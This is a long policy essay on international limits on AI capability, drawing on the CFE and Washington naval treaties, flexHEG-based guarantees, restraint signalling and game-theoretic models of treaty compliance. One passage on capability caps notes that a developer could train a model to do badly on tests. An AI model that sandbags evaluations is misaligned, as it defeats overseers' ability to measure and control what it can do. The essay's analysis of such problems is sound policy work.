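The rule applied to every country but constrained only the Soviet Union, which had more tanks in the area than the treaty allowed its whole alliance. Germany had the next most, with 7,133, just over half the limit for a single country. A similar rule for AI compute would also constrain only one country today, the United States.

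Equal ceilings required the Warsaw Pact to cut far more weapons than NATO. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Warsaw Pact had to destroy more than 34,600 weapons, over 30 percent of its arsenal. NATO had to destroy about 3,700, or 6 percent, excluding the weapons Germany had inherited from East Germany. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that such an outcome would have been inconceivable unless the Cold War had been nearly over.

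The treaty also divided Europe into zones. Each group could keep only 7,500 tanks in active units in the centre, around Germany and Poland, with higher ceilings for larger areas around it. That pushed forces back from the line where a war would probably have begun. The Soviet Union might then have moved them north towards Norway or south towards Turkey, so the treaty limited each group to 4,700 active tanks in those flank regions, which is the overall ceiling of 20,000 minus the 15,300 for the rest of Europe.

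Unlike the Washington powers, the CFE states had inspectors. Every party had to accept a set number of inspections, exchange detailed data each year and let other countries monitor it by satellite without interference. The rules were specific. A permanent storage site, for instance, needed a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates for equipment, so that inspectors could tell what went in and out.

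### Tanks beyond the Urals

A dispute began a day before the signing, when delegates exchanged data in Vienna and the Soviet figures were far below those Moscow had given in 1988. American officials put the gap at 20,000 to 40,000 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet diplomats replied that their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The number of Soviet units open to inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

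Estimates of the size of the move differ. *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written just before the exchange by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of Moscow, put it at 15,000 tanks or more. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* gives a total of about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and heavy guns. It adds that the Soviet Union broke no commitment, although NATO thought the move went against the spirit of the talks. The move had a large effect on the treaty. The cuts proposed when the talks began would have reduced the Warsaw Pact's weapons in Europe by about 60 percent, roughly twice what the final treaty required (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

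The Soviet Union had also reassigned about 6,300 weapons to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units, then claimed that the treaty didn't cover those units. The other 21 signatories rejected the claim, and many stopped ratifying until Moscow gave way. In June 1991, it agreed to make up for the tanks and guns in its naval units with equal cuts elsewhere. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals, about a quarter of those it had moved. The other states had no right to inspect that work, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that Moscow had to leave enough evidence for satellites to see. NATO confirmed that Russia eventually finished the work.

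The treaty still had some value after the Soviet army moved the tanks. To attack Western Europe, the army would have had to bring them back more than 2,000 kilometres by rail, which would have taken time and been visible from space. The treaty also let a party withdraw if another built up forces outside the area on a scale that threatened the balance within it.

### How the treaty lost a major party

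The CFE Treaty was designed for two opposing groups of states, but one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Its successor states divided the Soviet arms allowance at Tashkent in May 1992 (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023), and the treaty entered into force that year.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe then worked for some time. In 1995 Russia said that the war in Chechnya kept it from meeting its flank limits, and the parties relaxed them the following year. According to the Jamestown Foundation, all the signatories were reportedly satisfied, though Norway, Turkey and the Baltic states had been uneasy. In 1999 the parties signed a revised treaty that replaced the group ceilings with national ones. According to its preamble, published by the OSCE, the European security organisation, they had met the original target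 of no more than 40,000 tanks in the area.

But Russia's former allies were joining NATO. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic did so in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia in 2004. In 1990 the Warsaw Pact had declared 33,191 tanks and NATO 25,091. If the 12,497 tanks of the five allies that became these six countries are counted on NATO's side instead, NATO has 37,588 and the Soviet Union 20,694, some of which went to Ukraine and other new states. All sides had cut their forces by 2004, so the actual numbers were different, but equal ceilings for the two groups clearly no longer meant equal forces.

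NATO's members refused to ratify the revised treaty until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, so it never took effect. Russia complained about this and about NATO's expansion, and in December 2007 it suspended its participation, although the treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension. It stopped sharing data and accepting inspections. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, 21 months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

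### Which conditions AI chips and models meet

Both treaties limited weapons that people could count. The Washington powers listed every battleship by name. The CFE states had tens of thousands of tanks, so they defined a tank by its weight and gun and sent inspectors. When the 1991 settlement required the Soviet Union to scrap half of 933 tanks in Europe, the two sides agreed on 467.

People can count AI chips too, but chips are much easier to hide than tanks. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its lower estimate, a far wider range than any navy would have had for a rival's battleships. Inspectors might be able to narrow it. AI models can't be counted this way at all, because someone can make a thousand copies of a model without producing any physical object to count.

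Slow construction gave the naval powers time to respond. Under the Washington rules, a power could begin a replacement three years before the old ship reached retirement age, which suggests that the drafters expected a battleship to take about three years to build. A power also had to give two years' notice before leaving, so the others would have had about five years of warning before it could finish a new battleship. A single tank was quicker to build, but replacing thousands would still have taken years.

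Chips meet this condition only in part. A country without advanced chip factories needs years to build them, but a country that can already buy from such factories can add chips every quarter. If sales of computing power kept growing at the recent rate, they would be more than 9,000 times as large after ten years, the length of the Washington building pause, though growth can't stay that fast for so long. A new model can take months to train but only minutes or hours to copy.

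Distance made the regional limits worthwhile. It made up for much of Japan's disadvantage in ships, so Kato could accept a smaller fleet, and it would have delayed any return of the Soviet tanks. Distance does far less to weaken AI, since a model running in Texas can answer a user in Tokyo in a fraction of a second. A state that accepted fewer chips would therefore gain little from a promise to keep the leader's data centres far away. A regional limit would do even less to restrict an open-weight model, which can be copied anywhere, but it could still help keep chips out of a government's physical control.

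Whatever states limit, they also need a political settlement that supports the limits. Japan and Russia both left openly when the limits no longer suited their governments, so better detection of cheating alone would probably not have kept them in. An AI treaty based on today's shares of computing power could face the same problem if those shares changed, and its members might have less time to adjust it. The CFE states took eight years after the Warsaw Pact dissolved to agree on a treaty without groups of states, and they never brought it into force.

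## What limits on AI capability have been proposed between states?

Researchers have proposed some AI agreements that resemble the naval ratios of 1922 and others that would let the leading state stay ahead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sort them by what they promise other states. A balance of power guarantee is an assurance that AI development will not much change the relative power of a set of major states. A sovereignty guarantee is an assurance that one state's AI will not threaten other states' independence, even if that state gets far ahead.

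Both are meant to reassure a rival that expects to fall permanently behind and might otherwise attack first or take risks with its own AI to catch up.

### Caps on compute and test scores

Aarne and Petrie describe seven forms of balance-of-power guarantee. Some rely on a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed tamper-resistant processor beside an AI chip that proves how the chip is used or enforces rules on its use.

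| Guarantee | What states would count or control | Need for flexHEGs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training inputs | Model size, data or operations used in training | To check the figures |
| Cap on total compute | AI chips in data centres | None if states track chips |
| Cap on measured capability | Scores on tests | To check the results |
| Sharing of leading models | Who can use the best models | To share them securely |
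| Mutual veto | Permission to run chips or start large projects | To block work without permission |
| Single international project | Where the most advanced development happens | To check that nobody works outside it |
| Limit on military size | Weapons such as drones | None |

A cap on training inputs would stop a state from pulling ahead just by training on more chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same inputs, so models would keep improving under a fixed cap. Suppose training methods become twice as efficient each year. After three years, a model trained at the cap would be as good as one that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. A leader with spare chips could also use them to run AI systems that look for better methods. If its methods became three times as efficient each year while its rival's became twice as efficient, then after three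 years the leader's methods would be 27 times as efficient as at the start and the rival's 8 times. Both would have obeyed the cap, but the rival would need about 3.4 times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a strict cap of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³, and would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The monitoring threshold suits the cap because 16 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, even at their full rated speed.

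The draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it would not equalise the members' power. It would restrain the United States most, because most of the chips for large training runs are there. But the United States would still have the most chips for running the models the treaty allowed.

A cap on total compute in data centres would deal with the leader's spare chips directly. States could check compliance by tracking chips from the factory onwards, but agreeing on the numbers would be much harder. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so equal ceilings at China's level would require it to give up 86 percent. Even the 5 to 3 naval ratio that Japan came to reject would require it to give up 77 percent, unless China built more. If ceilings were proportional to current totals, the United States would give up far less, but they would preserve its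 lead, as a freeze would.

States could instead ban models that score above an agreed level on tests, whatever methods or chips their developers used. This cap on measured capability would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. However, a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes making tests robust against this as a very difficult open problem. The cap also would not limit how many copies of a model a state could run. If two states have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run 7 million copies and the other only 1 million, the first can put far more AI labour into its economy or its weapons.

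### Alternatives to a cap

A sharing rule would let the leader keep developing AI but require it to share its best models. In principle, a flexHEG could block a new model from running for users until it confirmed that certain foreign states had received the model. Aarne and Petrie think engineers would struggle to build this without a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime. They consider it more likely that states would enforce sharing by other means, and the developer might charge a market price. States that received the model would still depend on the leader for the next one unless they could train their own.

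Under a mutual veto, each group of states could block some of the others' AI activity. In the simplest version, every AI chip would need a licence from each group, and chips without a current licence would stop working. The veto is meant to give a lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it often. They compare it to deterrence by sabotage, in which states hold back because rivals could damage their AI projects, though withdrawing a licence would be less destructive.

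A veto doesn't set any particular balance of power, so the outcome would depend on how well each side bargained. The leader might also doubt that its rival would use a veto over all AI chips in a minor dispute if doing so would cut off hospitals and banks as well as the leading laboratories. States could restrict the veto to training runs that advance the frontier, or to large expansions in the use of existing models, but a narrower veto would be harder to implement.

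States could also move all frontier development into a single international project. If it worked, no state could build a better model alone, and flexHEGs could help check that none was trying. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political demand, but they think something close to it could develop from sharing or vetoes. The project would put the most advanced AI in one organisation. This would prevent any one state from dominating AI, but members would still have to agree on who ran the project and who could use its models.

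The limit on military size is the closest of the seven to the CFE Treaty. States would agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their current size, such as by not building huge fleets of drones. That would prevent the leading country from using better AI to build many more weapons, and inspectors could check it fairly easily. But the proposal relies on the assumption that AI needs new equipment to change the military balance. Aarne and Petrie point out that an army might become much stronger with the same equipment through better strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion. A country could also convert civilian drones for war. And if one country became far richer and more advanced than another, a limit on current weapons might no longer protect the weaker one.

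### Why leaders and laggards want different guarantees

Most balance of power guarantees would require the leader to give up or share a large technological advantage. A sovereignty guarantee would restrict only the uses of AI that threaten others most, so the leader would keep most of the benefits. The sacrifice v in the leader's decision, described earlier, would therefore be much smaller, and the leader might accept the guarantee even if it saw little danger of a hostile coalition.

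One proposed limit is a promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. The United States and the Soviet Union limited one such technology, missile defence, in a 1972 treaty that lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. States can write rules for technologies they already foresee, but AI might help discover a new way to destroy another country's missiles before it could launch them. To rule that out, inspectors would eventually have to monitor the leading state's whole research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems on monitored chips end up doing most of the research, though it would still be intrusive.

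Another version is a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that could threaten others, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as one of their most speculative ideas, that flexHEGs might one day prove that a drone will take part only in defence. It is also unclear what counts as defence, since a state might want to strike missile launchers on enemy territory before they fire again.

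A lagging state has a good reason to reject a sovereignty guarantee even if it believes the leader is sincere. Suppose its economy is 80 percent as large as the leader's today, and AI lets the leader grow by 20 percent a year while the lagging state grows by 5 percent. After ten years, the lagging state's economy is 21 percent as large as the leader's. If the leader then discovers a technology that the original promise didn't cover, the lagging state has much less to bargain with than before, though it might still have nuclear weapons.

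Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to push for a balance of power guarantee early, while their economies and armies still give them leverage. Leading states would much rather offer a sovereignty guarantee, if they could make it credible.

The argument depends on the lead growing. A state that is behind but expects to catch up can improve its position by waiting, so it may not want to commit to a ratio now. China could see itself this way. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy while they tried to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought the companies were probably many years behind.

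### How could a leader make restraint believable?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Patell and Guest assume for the sake of argument that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every domain indefinitely. They are not sure this is possible, but they worry that rivals might believe it is and start a war to prevent it.

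Companies, not the US government, develop the leading American models, but this makes only a limited difference because the government can buy their AI for military use and rivals may assume closer ties than exist. Patell and Guest cite research finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

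There are two reasons to doubt a state's promise of restraint. The power shift problem is that the state's behaviour today may reveal little about what it would do once nobody could stop it. The type shift problem is that its intentions may change, because voters elect someone else or its leaders develop new ambitions. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which are actions that make a promise more believable because they cost the state something. Political scientists developed these ideas mainly to explain threats, so two of the examples below involve preparations for war.

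| Signal | When the state pays | Does it pay if it keeps its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | No | Losing its reputation after breaking a public promise |
| Sunk cost | Immediately | Yes | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | Yes | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Immediately | It recovers some or all of the cost | Depositing assets with a third party |

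Suppose that a state would gain G by trampling its rivals, that it pays S whatever it does, and that it pays P only if it breaks its promise. Trampling leaves it with G − S − P, while restraint leaves it with −S. It therefore prefers restraint only when

P > G

S has dropped out, so sunk costs and instalment costs don't change what the state will want to do once it has the advantage. They don't reveal its intentions either. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 30 to any leader, and that an aggressive leader expects to gain another 50 by exploiting its rivals later. A restrained leader would give up as much as 30 to reassure them, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 80. No sacrifice can prove that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would always be willing to make a larger one.

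Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they raise P. A public promise ties a government's hands if breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited, and other countries might no longer have the power to punish the United States.

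To create a reducible cost, the United States could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. But an aggressive government could wait until it had the assets back and then attack. The United States could solve this by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and using them over a network. It would benefit from the chips the whole time, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

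The deposit would also have to be very large. Powerful AI might make the American economy ten times as large, and assets worth 3 percent of it today would then be worth only 0.3 percent. The United States might use its new military power to take the chips back, although it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival. Such a deposit would go against current policy. President Donald Trump said in November 2026 that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

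A stronger approach would be a foreclosure guarantee, which makes trampling difficult or impossible. For instance, developers could build AI systems that always refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to be sure that no secret model existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to design them. Each model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restriction, which could be dangerous because people might later need to correct a model's goals.

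Patell and Guest also suggest smaller steps that the United States could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a greater say before the president used force. This would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover a strike by AI-designed weapons, which could be over in hours without involving any soldiers. Some of these steps could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that the United States was about to have them.

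No one measure is likely to be enough, so Patell and Guest recommend combining several. They admit that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate if rivals were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, but rivals will probably be less certain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then trample others. The overall risk is 10 percent. If the rival would go to war over any risk above 8 percent, the United States could prevent war by cutting the last figure from 40 to 30 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the United States would have to cut that figure to below 8 percent.

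That is an argument for trying, but it applies mainly to the danger of war. A country might be confident that the United States would never threaten its survival and still expect the United States to use its AI lead to win trade disputes. The restraint Patell and Guest describe would not protect that country from that.

### Does sharing AI also spread its dangers?

There is also a case for keeping AI concentrated. Advanced AI might make it cheap to design weapons that no defence can stop, and training a model with given abilities gets cheaper over time. Deterrence becomes less reliable as more actors get such weapons, because some may be reckless or indifferent to retaliation. If each actor with dangerous AI had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 2 percent with two actors and 18 percent with twenty. On this view, a few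 governments should control the most powerful AI and stop everyone else from developing it.

The objection applies most directly to a rule that leaders must share their models. Caps don't require anyone to hand over a model, though falling costs would eventually let more states reach the capped level. Accepting the objection would also mean that countries outside the small group in control had to trust governments with no rivals left to restrain them, except perhaps each other.

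Petrie and Aarne propose controlled deployment, which would let another state use a model without giving it the weights. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only particular flexHEG-equipped chips could decrypt them. The other state could then run the model privately on those chips, but it couldn't copy the model elsewhere, change it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues add that the developer couldn't revoke this access. That would make it far more secure than access to an ordinary online service, which the supplier can cut off at any time.

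This is a good reply only if the hardware works extremely well. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to break into only one device to extract a powerful model, and the technology may take several years to develop. If the recipient's use is private, the developer can't watch for misuse, and if the access is irrevocable, the developer may be unable to withdraw a model whose safeguards turn out to be weak. Controlled deployment also doesn't teach the recipient how to build its own models, so it would reduce inequality in access but leave inequality in development largely as it was.

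### What governments have agreed to so far

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the end of the visit, they announced that the talks would continue and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Both described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages propose no limits on AI capability.

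On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these caps what a company may build, and no foreign government took part.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi's own remarks were more general.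 He said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Even if both armies followed it, the understanding would limit how they use AI, not how capable it is. An army could let AI choose every target and plan every attack as long as a person approved the operation. Checking for that approval would also be difficult. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEGs inside drones might prove that the drones wait for human approval, but they do not yet have a way to stop an army from swapping in ordinary chips once a war begins.

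The day after his meeting with Xi, Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win the AI race. KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

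Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules by restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing objected. Bessent defended staying ahead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. Unlike the dialogue and the promise about military decisions, the chip rules directly limit what another country can build, but they preserve the American lead and don't depend on China's consent.

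## Would states keep to a limit on AI capability?

Two states can both gain from a limit and still fail to keep it. No world government enforces promises between them, so each has to judge whether the other will still want to comply in five years. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It is hardest to solve when one state expects to become much stronger, as the state leading in AI might.

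### Why rivals doubt a rising state's promises

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states with rational leaders may still fail to agree on one. They may hide how strong or determined they are to get better terms. They may also be unable to trust each other to honour the terms, even if neither is hiding anything.

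Suppose two states share a benefit worth 100 a year. The winner of a war would take all of it for good, but the war would reduce it to 80 a year. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning today and will have an 80 percent chance from next year. If its rival fights today, the rival can expect 60 percent of 80, or 48 a year. If the rival waits, the rising state can then expect 64 a year from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves the rival with at most 36 a year. The rival will therefore fight now if it cares enough about the long run.

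Both states would rather split the benefit equally forever, which would give each of them 50, than fight a war today, which would give the rival 48 and the rising state 32. The rising state would gladly promise an equal split, but both states know that it could get 64 next year.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when bargaining fails in this way. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d the fraction of the benefit that a war destroys. If the states put enough weight on the future, the rival fights when

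Δ × (1 − d) > d

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. If the rising state's chance increased only to 60 percent, the left side would be 0.16. The rival could then keep as much as 52 by waiting, so it would have no reason to fight. If the shift takes decades, the rising state can also offer generous terms in the meantime, which may outweigh the distant loss for its rival.

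The rival in this example doesn't misunderstand anyone's intentions, so franker diplomacy wouldn't help. It could also have a reason to attack without fearing an invasion. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. A country that expected the United States to use AI to dictate trade terms could have this motive even if it were sure of surviving.

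States also can't always rely on the threat of later retaliation. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, and if winning an AI race gave a state permanent dominance, a rival that had trusted it might likewise have no later chance to respond.

Fearon applies this argument to Europe in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, which could destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, though it probably made Germany more willing to risk one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an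 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

The same theory gives a rising state a reason to accept a limit. In the example, a cap that held the rising state's chance of winning at 60 percent would prevent the war and leave that state with at least 48 a year instead of 32. Fearon points out that states that gained territory in classical European politics sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. The state leading in AI could accept a limit on itself for the same reason, provided that it feared an attack.

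However, the chips that states would bargain over are also a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed. A state that gave up many of its chips would similarly be less able to resist the next demand. Powell finds that bargaining over sources of power breaks down only when a single concession causes a large jump in power, which is a reason to cut chip stocks in small steps.

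### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two states would keep an AI agreement that they had already signed. Each state can comply or secretly cheat, such as by training a forbidden model. Once one state detects the other's cheating, it abandons the agreement too and an unrestricted race begins. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of both sides complying, which the model sets at 1.
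- U(W) is the value of winning the race and avoiding a catastrophe. A state with a U(W) of 2 values dominance twice as much as continued cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to cheat wins the race.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. A state that cheats first can therefore expect U(W), multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and by its chance of winning. Both states prefer to comply when

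U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). The first two terms then multiply to 1.35, so the agreement holds as long as P(W|D), the cheater's chance of winning, is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 74 percent. That chance depends on how quickly the other side detects the cheating. If it notices almost immediately, the race starts nearly level and the cheater's chance is close to 50 percent, but months of undetected work could raise it well above that.

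Aarne and Petrie derive their figure for P(doom) by starting from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher number because the respondents were presumably allowing for the possibility that states would coordinate, and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war caused by the race.

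The figure of 1.5 for U(W) is much harder to defend. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on how much it expected to have under the agreement, while a state that mainly wanted to keep what it had would have a U(W) near 1. The figure is a compromise between the two, and the result depends heavily on it. At a U(W) of 2, the 74 percent falls to 56 percent, and at 3 it falls to 37 percent.

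This also shows that inspections make a difference only when U(W) falls within a certain range, which is 1.11 to 2.22 if P(doom) is 0.1. Below that range, states would comply even if cheating guaranteed victory. Above it, an even chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile, so even instant detection wouldn't save the agreement. Inspectors also can't measure how much a foreign leader wants to dominate the world, and the next leader may want it more.

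### A correction and a relaxed assumption

Aarne and Petrie also give a level of risk above which states would comply however likely the cheater was to win. They put it at 1/U(W), but this doesn't follow from their own inequality. The most tempting case is one in which the cheater is certain to win, so that P(W|D) equals 1. Compliance then requires

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1

which rearranges to

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

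For a U(W) of 1.5, the correct level is 33 percent, while the published formula gives 67 percent. The two levels are equal only when U(W) is 2. Above that, the published formula makes agreements look safer than they are. With a U(W) of 4, it implies that any risk above 25 percent is enough to stop states from cheating. But at a risk of 30 percent, a cheater with an even chance of winning could expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, so it would cheat. The mistake doesn't affect the 74 percent in the example, which comes from the original inequality.

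Even the corrected level shouldn't be treated as exact, because Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a cheater far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to develop AI more safely. That would lower the risk and make cheating attractive again.

A less realistic feature of the model is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. Let L be what the loser keeps. The condition becomes

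(1 − P(doom)) × [U(W) × P(W|D) + L × (1 − P(W|D))] < 1

If L is 0.3, the original example gives 68 percent instead of 74. The table shows, under different assumptions, how likely the first state to cheat must be to win for cheating to be worthwhile.

| U(W) | Risk 10%, loser keeps nothing | Risk 10%, loser keeps 0.3 | Risk 30%, loser keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | 90% | Never pays |
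| 1.5 | 74% | 68% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 48% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 30% | 48% |

A sovereignty guarantee would raise L by protecting the loser's independence. A rival would then have less reason to start a war to avoid losing, but each state would also have less to fear from breaking an agreement and racing.

When the condition holds, each state prefers to comply as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble cooperating if this were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. In practice, they would also have to interpret ambiguous evidence. If inspectors found a secret data centre in one state, the other state would wonder how many more they had missed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offending state could accept more intrusive inspections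 for a while to rebuild trust.

The design of the agreement also affects whether states would keep to it. If states only verify each other's activities, they keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a state can respond quickly if the other cheats. But both sides can also immediately switch those chips to forbidden work, which could make the collapse of the agreement very dangerous. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder. But a state that found a way around the block would have a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

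### Would the leader sign in the first place?

The example assumes two equal states, but one may already be well ahead before they sign, and it will compare the agreement with its chances in an open race. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could make sense even for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning, given plausible values for the other terms. At the values in their own example, however, that leader would refuse, because it could expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. It would sign if its U(W) were below 1.39 or if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 percent.

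The laggard could also offer concessions. With a 20 percent chance of winning, it can expect only 0.27 from a race (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2). If the two sides can transfer value without loss, an agreement worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the laggard would leave both better off than racing. The agreement would restrain the leader but preserve some of its lead, as the naval ratios of 1922 did for the United States.

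An unequal deal may be easier to sign than to maintain. The laggard would have to keep making concessions for as long as the leader kept its advantage, because the leader could otherwise leave and race. A later government in the laggard state might see the terms as a humiliation, as many in Japan came to see the 60 percent ratio. The two sides may also fail to find terms that both accept if they disagree about the odds, for example if the leader thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning the race and the laggard thinks its own chance is 50 percent.

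### How better methods erode a fixed cap

A fixed cap on training compute would also loosen as training methods improved. Researchers measure this with effective compute, meaning the operations used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If a cap stays fixed and efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the effective compute it allows after t years is

cap × aᵗ

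If efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap on compute allows 27 times as much effective compute after three years as it did when states signed it. To keep effective compute constant, states would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year.

An agreed ratio can also become less effective over time. Suppose a treaty allows the leader twice as much compute as its rival. If the leader's methods become six times as efficient each year and the rival's become three times as efficient, the ratio of their effective compute doubles annually.

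| Years after signing | Effective compute under a fixed cap, at 3 times a year | Leader's advantage, at 6 against 3 times a year | Cap needed to hold effective compute still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 10²⁴ operations |
| 1 | 3 | 4 to 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 | 8 to 1 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 27 | 16 to 1 | 3.7 × 10²² |

These growth rates are illustrative. A gap as wide as six to three might not last, because methods spread through publications, job changes and espionage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which would help a rival catch up. The rival might also innovate faster. If the rates were reversed, the leader's two-to-one advantage would become a one-to-four disadvantage in three years.

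The starting cap in the last column comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would also require monitoring of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If the states reduced that threshold along with the cap, it would fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, including many that ordinary businesses use. Aarne and Petrie recognise that computations below a fixed threshold could eventually become dangerous, and they expect states to renegotiate thresholds over time.

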